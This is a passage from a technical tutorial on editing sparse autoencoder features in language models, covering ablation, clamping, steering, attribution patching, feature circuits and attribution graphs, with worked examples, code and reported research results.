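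Mean ablation and zero ablation can have different effects when the average is over prompts from a single task. Suppose a feature for repeated names has the value 8 at the second "John" in every IOI prompt. Its average at that position is also 8, so mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation removes the feature. To test whether the model uses the repetition, one can set the feature to zero or replace it with its average over prompts without a repeated name.

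Scaling leaves a feature at zero wherever it was inactive, so it preserves the pattern of activity across tokens. Clamping and adding can introduce a feature into text where it would not otherwise occur, which makes them the usual edits for changing what a model writes.

Patching needs two prompts whose tokens correspond, such as two IOI prompts that differ only in a name. It also divides up an ordinary patch of the whole activation. If x′ is the activation on the other prompt, then

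```
x′ − x  =  Σ (g_i − f_i) d_i  +  (error′ − error)
```

Patching all the features and the error term therefore has the same effect as replacing x with x′. If patching all the features but not the error term has much less effect, the SAE fails to capture part of the difference between the prompts.

### Why a clamp is an addition

The third column follows from the earlier result that an error-preserving splice passes on x + W_dec (f′ − f), where f′ holds the edited features. If the edit only sets entry i to c, this becomes

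```
passed on  =  x + (c − f_i) d_i
```

If an edit changes several features, the total change to the activation is the sum of their terms. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines steering and both kinds of ablation as vectors added to the activation.

In the two-dimensional example, x = (3, 0.5), f = (2, 0, 0), and the error term is (1, 0.5). Editing feature 1, whose direction is (1, 0), gives the following vectors:

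| Edit of feature 1 | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| Ablate | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Double | (5, 0.5) | (4, 0) |
| Clamp to 5 | (6, 0.5) | (5, 0) |
| Add 5 | (8, 0.5) | (7, 0) |

Clamping to 5 adds only 3 here because the feature already had the value 2. At a token with x = (0.5, 3), feature 1 is inactive, so the same clamp adds 5 and gives (5.5, 3). At a token with x = (7, 0.5), the feature has the value 6, so the clamp subtracts 1 and gives (6, 0.5). A clamp meant to amplify a feature therefore weakens it wherever its value was already above c.

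The clamp has also turned (3, 0.5) and (7, 0.5) into the same vector, so the input to later layers no longer shows at which of these tokens the feature was stronger. Adding 5 instead gives (8, 0.5) and (12, 0.5), which keeps the difference. Clamping a feature therefore both changes its average level and removes its variation between tokens.

As in Wu's steering example, adding a multiple of d_i needs no SAE in the loop. For Gemma 2 2B, the researcher can copy one vector of 2,304 numbers out of the decoder and discard the SAE's other 75 million weights. Clamping a single feature doesn't need the whole SAE either. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a feature's activation depends only on its own encoder weights:

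```python
w, b, d = sae.W_enc[:, i], sae.b_enc[i], sae.W_dec[i]
f_i = torch.relu(x @ w + b)               # a plain ReLU SAE
y = x + (c - f_i).unsqueeze(-1) * d
```

Computing a single feature's activation in a JumpReLU SAE also requires that feature's threshold. If an SAE subtracts the decoder bias from the input x, the computation must do the same. A TopK SAE requires the full encoder, because whether a feature is active depends on how it ranks against the others.

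### Making the edit in code

In SAELens, one function is enough for all six edits:

```python
from functools import partial

def edit(f, hook, i, value):
    f[:, 1:, i] = value                   # every token but the first
    return f

sae.use_error_term = True
name = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"
logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae],
    fwd_hooks=[(name, partial(edit, i=1000, value=0.0))])
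```

For a mean ablation or a clamp, `value` is a different number. For a patch, it is the slice `[:, 1:, 1000]` of the feature activations cached on the other prompt. Scaling uses `*=` instead of `=`, and adding uses `+=`. The SAELens guide's ablation example for HookedSAETransformer leaves the error term off, so it needs the `use_error_term` line above.

When generation uses a key-value cache, the function above edits the prompt but silently skips the tokens the model writes. Each pass after the prompt handles a single token, so `f[:, 1:]` is empty. A hook for generation has to check whether it is handling the prompt or a later token.

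The edit belongs at `hook_sae_acts_post`, after the nonlinearity. At `hook_sae_acts_pre`, a JumpReLU threshold could set a small clamp value back to zero. In a TopK SAE, raising one feature there could push another out of the top k, changing two features instead of one.

### One edit can switch on other features

Encoding the clamped vector (6, 0.5) again gives

```
feature 1:   6.0 − 1 =  5.0   →  5
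feature 2:   0.5 − 1 = −0.5   →  0
feature 3:   4.0 − 3 =  1.0   →  1
```

where 4.0 is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5. Feature 3 was inactive before and nobody edited it, but it now has the value 1.0. In general, if w_j is the encoder vector of feature j, the edit changes that feature's input to the nonlinearity by

```
(c − f_i) · (w_j · d_i)
```

In the example this is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which takes feature 3 from −0.8 to 1.0. Clamping feature 1 to any value above about 3.3 switches feature 3 on. Feature directions in real SAEs also overlap, so a strong edit of one feature can activate many others. The later layers receive only the vector, and nothing in it marks feature 1 as the one the experimenter meant to change.

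Setting feature 3 back to zero doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (5.4, −0.3), which turns feature 3 off but also lowers feature 1 from 5 to 4.4. A more useful precaution is to encode the edited vector again and list the features that changed. If several unrelated features have become strong, a smaller edit is easier to interpret.

This check can't detect what an ablation leaves in the error term. Encoding the ablated vector (1, 0.5) again activates no features, so feature 1 appears to be gone.

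### Clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet and since

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of brain science. A feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model, so they required evidence that changing the feature's activation leads to relevant behaviour. They obtained this evidence by clamping features.

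Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), who adopt the clamp in *Steering LLMs?*, write that it keeps the error term. This mattered for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

The values that Templeton and colleagues used to clamp features in Claude 3 Sonnet don't transfer to other SAEs. They rescaled both the model's activations and the feature values, so a value of 5 in their units could be a large or a tiny change in another model.

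Much current work uses the same clamp and differs mainly in how it sets the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen apply it to Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs from the first Gemma Scope at layers 17 and 32, and choose a separate clamp value for each feature, between 100 and 575. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamp one feature to 10 or 12 after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Their TopK SAE has 32 active features per token, and the clamp leaves the other features unchanged.

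Other researchers add a vector instead of clamping a feature. Guo and colleagues add a fixed multiple of one decoder direction. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) change many features at once, at every layer. For each feature, they subtract its average activation in texts without some attribute, such as positive sentiment, from its average in texts with it. The differences form a vector v, and the edit replaces the features f with f + αv. A positive α steers towards the attribute and a negative α steers away from it. This method drops the error term, so it needs a different baseline, discussed below.

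Adding is probably the better default for measuring a feature's effect, because it changes every token by the same amount and preserves the variation between tokens. Clamping is better for studying the effect of a fixed level of the feature.

### Which tokens and which layers

An ablation changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, so editing only the last token can miss the effect completely. Guo and colleagues ablate at every token after the first. They studied feature-task pairs, choosing the features with a statistical test on their activations. In 37% of these pairs in GPT-2, 30% in Gemma 2 2B and 29% in Gemma 2 9B, gradients predicted a noticeable effect from ablating the feature, while a linear prediction from its value at the last token showed almost no effect. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B the share was only 4%, but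 there were just 23 pairs. A safe way to find out where a feature matters is to ablate it at all tokens first, then at one position at a time.

Anyone clamping a feature has to decide whether to include the first token. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp it with all the others, while Guo and colleagues leave it unedited. Feature values at the first token can be so high that a clamp subtracts a large amount there while adding at every other token, which may produce effects that have little to do with the feature's meaning. Running the edit both with and without the first token takes one extra forward pass.

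Edits at several layers can accumulate. Suppose two neighbouring layers have the toy SAE and the block between them adds nothing. Clamping feature 1 to 5 at both layers has the same effect as clamping it once, because its value is already 5 at the second layer. Adding 5 at both layers gives (13, 0.5), twice the intended change. In real models, the accumulation lies between these two cases, since each SAE has its own features and each block responds to the edit. A strength tuned for adding at one layer is therefore likely to be too high when added at every layer.

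SAEs placed after the edited layer show how the edit changes later features, unless the researcher fixes those features at their values from the unedited run. If an SAE reconstructs an MLP's output, fixing both its features and its error term keeps that output from responding to the edit. Comparing this run with the ordinary edited run shows how much of the edit's effect passes through that MLP. Fixing both the features and the error term of a later residual-stream SAE at every token would remove the edit's effect on the model's output.

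### Choosing the strength

Raw feature values are a poor unit for comparing experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini's text mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, but they used 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the values for Gemma 2 9B start at 100. A more useful measure is the length of the edit, |c − f_i| · ‖d_i‖, relative to the length of the activation. For example, activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have an average length of 149, so adding 100 along a direction of length 1 makes an edit about two thirds as long as the average activation.

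Stating an edit's strength relative to the feature's usual range shows whether the edited value could occur naturally. Guo and colleagues tested edits of three sizes. When they moved a feature up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation, the answer's log-probability changed almost exactly in proportion to the edit, and a gradient predicted the change with a median ratio of 1.00 in all four models. When the edit was as large as the feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient still predicted the correct sign of the change for nearly every feature. At five times the maximum, the effect per unit of strength differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

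An effect that appears only at several times a feature's maximum observed activation is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal values, though it can still be useful for changing the text. For understanding the model, it is better to stay within the observed range and report results at a few strengths, including negative ones. If a small increase and an equal decrease don't have roughly opposite effects, a single number doesn't describe the response at that step size.

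One can also set the steering strength α by its effect on the output. Kaneko and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, then adjust α until it averages 0.05 nats per token (nats are the units of KL when using natural logarithms). They repeat the comparison at 0.01 and 0.10. Matching the KL makes comparisons between SAEs fairer, since no SAE can score better just by changing the output more. But two edits with the same KL can still differ in how specific their effects are.

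Researchers have to choose the strength of an edit on different prompts from the ones they use to measure the final result, whatever unit the strength is in. Otherwise they pick the value that happened to work best on the test prompts and overestimate the effect. Jørgensen and Hansen generate 20 responses for each feature and strength, use some of them to choose the strength and the rest to score it, and repeat this with different splits.

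### Control runs

Four runs make an edit interpretable:

```
original model       x
unedited splice      x_hat + error       (x_hat alone if the edit drops the error)
random feature       x + (c − f_i) ‖d_i‖ · d_j / ‖d_j‖
random direction     x + (c − f_i) ‖d_i‖ · u
```

Here j is another feature of the same SAE, and u is a random vector of length 1. Both random edits have the same length as the real one at every token, and are best repeated with several choices of j and u. When the output is sampled text, all runs should use the same prompts and random seeds, as Kaneko and colleagues do, so that chance differences in sampling are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the edit.

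A random feature is a fairer control than a random direction because it points in a direction the model tends to use. Later layers barely respond to most random directions, as the tests on GPT-2 showed for reconstruction errors, so almost any real feature has a larger effect than a random direction.

In an ablation experiment, the comparison feature has to be active on the same tokens, because ablating an inactive feature does nothing. If 80 of 16,384 features are active at a token, a random feature has a 0.5% chance of being active there. Kaneko and colleagues compared the strongest features in GPT-2 Large with other active features of matched activation. Ablating the strongest features increased the KL divergence from the original output by 0.229, against 0.151 for the matched ones. Both ablations changed the activation by nearly the same proportion, so the size of the edit did not explain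 the difference.

Clamping an unrelated feature can help show whether a side effect comes from the feature being studied or from clamping itself. When O'Brien and colleagues took a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini refuse requests and clamped it to 12, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 36%. Clamping an unrelated feature for Western philosophy also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases by more, so the damage seems to come from strong clamping in general and not from a conflict between refusal and ability.

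An experiment is not very informative if neither the real edit nor the control changes anything. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements of medical urgency. They clamped 20 features to the average value those features had taken in cases the model judged correctly, then to twice that value. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 emergencies the model had missed or made it miss any of the 65 it had found. Clamping random features changed nothing either.

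These features may have no influence on the judgement, but there are other explanations. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens and had 1,455 active features per token, so it was far from sparse, and moving 20 features to ordinary values may have been too small an edit. A fault in the hook would give the same result. Clamping one of the features far above its maximum would serve as a positive control. If the text doesn't change, the edit probably isn't reaching the model.

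### Separating the edit from reconstruction damage

If feature 1 in the toy example is ablated without the error term, x changes by (−2, 0) from the ablation and by another (−1, −0.5) from the missing error. Ablating feature 2 without the error term also changes x, from (3, 0.5) to (2, 0), even though feature 2 was inactive. If ablating a feature has an effect where that feature is inactive, this is a clear sign of reconstruction damage.

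As the edit strength α approaches zero, the effect of a real edit disappears, but the effect of leaving out the autoencoder's error term remains. Any gap between the spliced model's score at α = 0 and the original model's score is therefore damage from the splice. This damage also stays the same when α changes sign or when a random feature replaces the real one.

The experiment by Kaneko and colleagues shows how large this cost can be. Their method trains the features at each layer to predict those of the next layer, and steering inserts these sparse layers throughout the model without error terms. They ran GPT-2 Large with everything inserted and α set to zero:

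| Method | KL from the original model | Perplexity | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.137 | +11.8% | −4.3 points |
| Same training schedule, but predicting the next activation | 0.101 | +8.4% | −2.9 points |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.083 | +6.8% | −2.2 points |

LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage. All of these changes occur before any steering. Even the smallest KL in the table exceeds the 0.05 that Kaneko and colleagues allow for the steering itself. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different kinds of text, but measuring from the original model would clearly have mixed a large reconstruction effect into every result. It would also have favoured the method with the best reconstruction, whether or not its features steered better. Kaneko and colleagues therefore measure each steering effect from the same method's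 run at α = 0 and report the reconstruction damage separately.

Running the edit with and without the error term shows whether its effect in the spliced model matches its effect in the original. In a made-up case, the logit difference on IOI might be:

| | No edit | Feature ablated | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Error dropped | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

Comparing 1.4 with 3.0 would attribute a drop of 1.6 to the feature, but half of that drop comes from the missing error term. Using the proper baseline reduces the estimate to 0.8. In the original model, the feature accounts for only 0.5, and the 0.3 difference suggests that the error term partly compensates for the lost feature.

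## Finding the features that cause a behaviour

An SAE has tens of thousands of features, and only a few matter for any one behaviour. Ablating every active feature in turn would find them, but if 80 features are active per token, a 15-token prompt takes more than a thousand runs for one layer. Most searches therefore use a fast estimate to shortlist features, and ablate only those.

### The procedure

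1. Choose a metric and a contrast. The metric is one number computed from the logits, such as the logit difference on IOI. The contrast is a second prompt that differs only in the property under study, for example one with the two names swapped. If there is no natural contrast, zero can serve as the new value of each feature.
2. List the features that are active on either prompt, token by token. Features that are active only on the contrast prompt belong on the list, because patching switches them on.
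3. Estimate each feature's effect on the metric.
4. Ablate or patch the few dozen features with the largest estimates, one at a time, with the error term in place. Ablate the error term too, for comparison.
5. Look at the texts that activate the surviving features, form a hypothesis about what they represent, and test it on the original model by changing the prompt, without an SAE.

Ablation can confirm that a feature matters, but it doesn't test whether the researcher has described the feature correctly. The researcher guessed the description from examples, and the last step tests that guess.

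### Attribution patching

The usual estimate is attribution patching, which treats the metric m as a straight line around the current activation:

```
effect of feature i  ≈  (new value − old value) · ∂m/∂f_i
∂m/∂f_i              =  g · d_i
```

Here g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation at the hook point. In the toy SAE, with x = (3, 0.5), feature 1 has an activation of 2 and the decoder direction (1, 0). Suppose the gradient at this activation is (0.5, −0.2). Then

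```
gradient for feature 1:   0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0       =   0.5
ablating feature 1:       (0 − 2) × 0.5           =  −1.0
removing the error term:  −(0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5)  =  −0.4
```

If the metric is a logit difference of 3, ablating feature 1 should lower it to an estimated 2. Replacing the feature's activation with 5, its value on another prompt, should raise the metric by 3 × 0.5, to 4.5. The last line treats the error term (1, 0.5) as another component with its own effect.

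One backward pass gives g at every token, and multiplying it by the decoder gives the gradient for every feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, need two forward passes and one backward pass for a pair of prompts, however many features there are. For ablation, a single prompt is enough:

```python
name, saved = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post", {}

def keep(x, hook):
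    x.retain_grad()
    saved["x"] = x

logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, keep)])
metric = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]    # two token IDs
metric.backward()

f = sae.encode(saved["x"].detach())
grad = saved["x"].grad @ sae.W_dec.T      # g · d_i for every feature
effect = (0 - f) * grad                   # for a patch, replace 0
top = effect[0, 1:].sum(0).abs().topk(30)
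```

This code runs the model without an SAE, so the gradients at earlier layers are exact. Marks and colleagues instead splice in many SAEs at once, which would normally distort the gradients at earlier layers. They prevent this by copying the gradient at each SAE's output straight to its input during the backward pass.

The last line of the code adds up the effects over all tokens, which suits free text. For prompts built from a template, such as those for IOI, keeping the positions separate and averaging over prompts is better. Averages can hide features whose effects cancel, so prompts that name Mary first and prompts that name John first need separate averages.

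### When the gradient misleads

A gradient only describes how the metric responds to very small changes, but an ablation can be a large change. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as a simple case where the estimate fails. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect. But setting x to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0.

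The softmax in an attention head can have the same effect. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to a feature barely alters the weights, but removing the feature might shift that weight to another token. *AtP* (2024) describes such false negatives for the queries and keys that feed the softmax. To avoid them, it computes the actual change in the attention weights and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after that.

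Integrated gradients are a more general remedy. They replace the gradient at the starting point with the average gradient over points between the old and new values. In the example, the gradient is 0 from x = 2 to x = 1 and 1 from x = 1 to x = 0. The average is 0.5, so the estimated change is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

The estimate depends on how many points the gradient is averaged over. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of the curve 1 − e^(−5x), which falls by 0.993 between x = 1 and x = 0. The gradient at x = 1 predicts a fall of only 0.034. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced points, starting from zero, predicts 1.26, and using a hundred points predicts 1.02.

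Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points was much more accurate there. It has to be computed one layer at a time, because changing an activation at one layer also changes the later ones, so the extra computation grows with both the number of points and the number of layers.

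Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with real patches for connections between model components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the real effects. An overestimate only leads to an unnecessary ablation, but a feature whose effect is wrongly estimated as zero never reaches the shortlist. The extra compute is therefore worth spending on early layers and on features likely to act through attention.

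Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how to spot unreliable estimates in advance. If δ is the change to the activation and H the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, then

```
real effect  =  g · δ  +  ½ δᵀ H δ  +  remainder
```

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Computing the second term takes one more backward pass, and the ratio of its size to that of the first term serves as a reliability score. If the score is close to 1, even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. In the toy case, δ is (−2, 0). If the second derivative along the first coordinate is 0.4, the correction is ½ × (−2)² × 0.4 = 0.8, so the predicted drop shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. The score is 0.8, which is high enough to show that the first-order estimate is unreliable.

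Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component, so looking only at the component doesn't reveal the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. They haven't tested the correction on SAE features. With only a few dozen candidates, it is simpler to run the ablations.

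### Why correlation is a poor substitute

Many searches rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour, without using gradients. Guo and colleagues call the measures used for these rankings discovery scores. Examples are correlations, differences between class averages, and the coefficients of a linear probe, which here means a regression of the model's output on a feature's activation. They prove that, in general, no such score determines the effect of editing a feature.

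Running a model on ordinary prompts shows only how it responds to the activations those prompts produce. An edit usually moves the activation in a direction in which it didn't vary across those prompts, so two models could give the same output on every prompt and still respond differently to the edit. Guo and colleagues give a small example in which two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate doesn't change the output. SAE features that usually occur together can mislead a researcher in the same way.

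Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four models and looked at the ablations that changed the output. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because the probe reads only the last token. If a feature is never active there, the probe predicts zero, which counts as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

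The choice of score also changed which features ranked highest. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, while a statistical importance test did so 3 times and the probe coefficient once. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the Gemma 2 9B feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results. Discovery scores are still useful for finding candidates, but the ranking should come from gradients or ablations.

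### What GPT-2 Small knows about the repeated name

The IOI study by Kissane and colleagues applies the whole procedure to a question that the head-level account had left open. Heads in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small detect that "John" occurs twice, and they pass on some information about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues had not been able to determine whether this information was John's absolute position, the distance between the two mentions, or something else.

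Kissane and colleagues spliced in their SAE for the attention output of layer 5, one of the layers whose reconstruction preserved performance on the task. They kept the error term and ablated one feature at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one of 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. Ablating the error term had comparatively little effect.

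The three features matter for different prompts:

| Feature | Prompts where it matters | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7515, 27535 | "John and Mary … John" | a repeated word that first stood before "and" |
| 44256 | "Mary and John … John" | a repeated word that first stood after "and" |

All three features come mainly from the same head. Its attention pattern is similar in both cases, so the difference would have been very hard to notice without splitting the head's output into features. The same three features also stood out in a test of what reaches the layer-7 and layer-8 heads that steer later attention away from the repeated name. The unexplained information seemed to be just whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

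To test this without the SAE, the group replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs recorded on other prompts. These prompts had different names, an extra sentence at the start, and more text between the two mentions of the repeated name. Only the order relative to "and" stayed the same. They scored the result as

```
share kept  =  (patched − zeroed) / (original − zeroed)
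```

where each term is an average logit difference and "zeroed" means setting the same outputs to zero. About 93% of the effect survived, so neither the absolute position nor the distance between the mentions can matter much.

The information could still have been a general label such as "second name in the sentence". To check, they replaced "and" with "alongside" in the prompts and changed nothing else. The names stayed in the same order, so the effect of a general label should have survived, but only about 43% of the effect did. The word "and" is therefore important, but either some of the information doesn't depend on it or "alongside" partly activates the same features. This evidence doesn't quite support the claim that only the position relative to "and" matters.

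The group then looked at how later heads use the features. They followed one route, in which head 6 of layer 8 carries the layer-5 output from the second "John" to the last token. Head 9 of layer 9 uses it there to decide how much to attend to the second name in the opening clause. For fixed attention patterns, this route's contribution to the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

```
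score  =  Σ_i Σ_j  f_i h_j (d_iᵀ M e_j)  +  terms with an error or bias
```

Here f_i and d_i are the activations and directions of the layer-5 features, h_j and e_j are those of a residual-stream SAE at the second name, and M combines the weights of the two heads. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this score. All the terms that contain an SAE error explained about 15%.

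The sign of these pairs' effect depends on the order of the names. In "Mary and John", the pairs reduce attention to the second name, John, as the head-level account would predict. In "John and Mary", they increase attention to the second name, Mary. So the layer-8 head, known for suppressing attention to the wrong name, sometimes increases attention to the right one. This part of the study used the weights and recorded activations for one route and did not edit the pairs themselves.

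### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues automate the search that the IOI study did by hand, layer by layer, and extend it to the whole model. They attach SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and build a graph in which each node is one feature or one error term at one token. They estimate each node's effect on the metric with attribution patching or integrated gradients, and the nodes whose effect is above a threshold form the circuit.

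An edge connects an earlier node u to a later node d. Its weight estimates how much changing u alters the metric by way of d:

```
edge weight  ≈  (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (new u − old u)
```

Suppose u changes by −2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.4 to the metric. The edge from u to d then has a weight of −2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4. The method removes edges below a second threshold.

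To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average and compute

```
faithfulness  =  (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))
```

where m(empty) is the score with all nodes at their averages. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.3, its faithfulness is 2.1 / 2.8, or 75%.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" or "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison is biased towards the features, because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector that can carry many kinds of information. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance, which is consistent with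 the later Gemma experiment on the same task, but removing the error nodes for the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. The scores cover only layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers respond to particular words and don't carry over to new sentences.

A circuit small enough to read accounts for less of the model's performance. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. The annotations describe a plausible mechanism in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help move that information to the end of the clause, and a last group promotes the matching verb form.

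The circuits also have a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 features. By looking at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and ablated them. They call the method SHIFT. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

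| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% on gender means that the output carries no information about it. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. After retraining on the same biased data, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never uses. Ablating the neurons helped much less, even though Marks and colleagues had the advantage of choosing them with the balanced labels.

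It is a strong result for a small model and a bias that people easily recognise. Features for "she" or for traditionally female names are easy to spot in a list of 67. A classifier that relied on sentence length or formatting would be harder to correct this way, because a person might not recognise those features as irrelevant.

### Attribution graphs

Each edge in a sparse feature circuit is an approximation, because MLPs and attention layers are nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a substitute for the model in which the connections between features are exactly linear on a given prompt. The substitute uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single node can then represent a concept that would otherwise need a new feature at every layer.

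They construct the substitute in two stages. The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The local replacement model then adds corrections for one particular prompt:

| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | transcoder features | transcoder features + stored error |
| Attention patterns | computed as usual | stored from the original run |
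| Normalisation factors | computed as usual | stored from the original run |
| Result | same top token on 50% of test prompts | same output on this prompt |

The 50% figure is for the largest transcoder of an 18-layer test model. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of the linear connection between the two features, and the incoming edges add up to the target's input before its threshold is applied. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often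 remain, so they group similar features by hand.

With frozen attention patterns, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. On IOI, the answer depends on whether the last heads attend to Mary or John, so the graph would omit the deciding step. The analysis of feature pairs in GPT-2 Small covers that step.

The substitute can match the original model's outputs while working differently, so the group checks each graph by editing features in the original. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku answering "36+59=", one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the group set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their values, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, which is the last digit of 9+9.

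Suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits, but both edits support the claim that the paths are separate. They also hold the attention patterns fixed during the edits, so the check, like the graph, misses any effect that works by changing those patterns.

A graph like this suits a question about one prompt, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. For a behaviour that occurs across many prompts, averaging attribution-patching estimates is simpler and works with any SAE.

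### AI agents that search for features

AI agents can now attempt to search an SAE, which involves writing test texts, comparing candidate features and ruling out explanations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese, cats and tax filings. For each concept, the agent had to name the single best feature among 131,072 in an SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Before answering, it could submit its own texts and see which features they activated and how strongly.

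Three scores, each averaged over the concepts, compare that feature with one from an expert baseline. Rank measures how strongly the feature activates relative to all the others. Selectivity measures how well it separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that don't. For steering, Tan and colleagues add the feature's direction while Gemma answers unrelated questions. Another model then rates how much the concept appears in the answers, compared with no edit and with a random direction.

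| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The agents come close to the experts on selectivity but reach only about half the experts' steering score. The design of the task explains at least part of this gap, though Tan and colleagues take it as a weakness of the agents. The agents could only measure activations, so they could not check whether a feature affected the output. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that anyone working from activations alone would have trouble finding features that steer well. Some of the expert features also come from Neuronpedia's public presets for steering, which gives the expert baseline an advantage on the steering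 score.

The agents clearly caused some of the failures themselves. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of texts but submitted a feature that activated at 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and at 4.50 on its English translation. Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that reached an activation of 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible.

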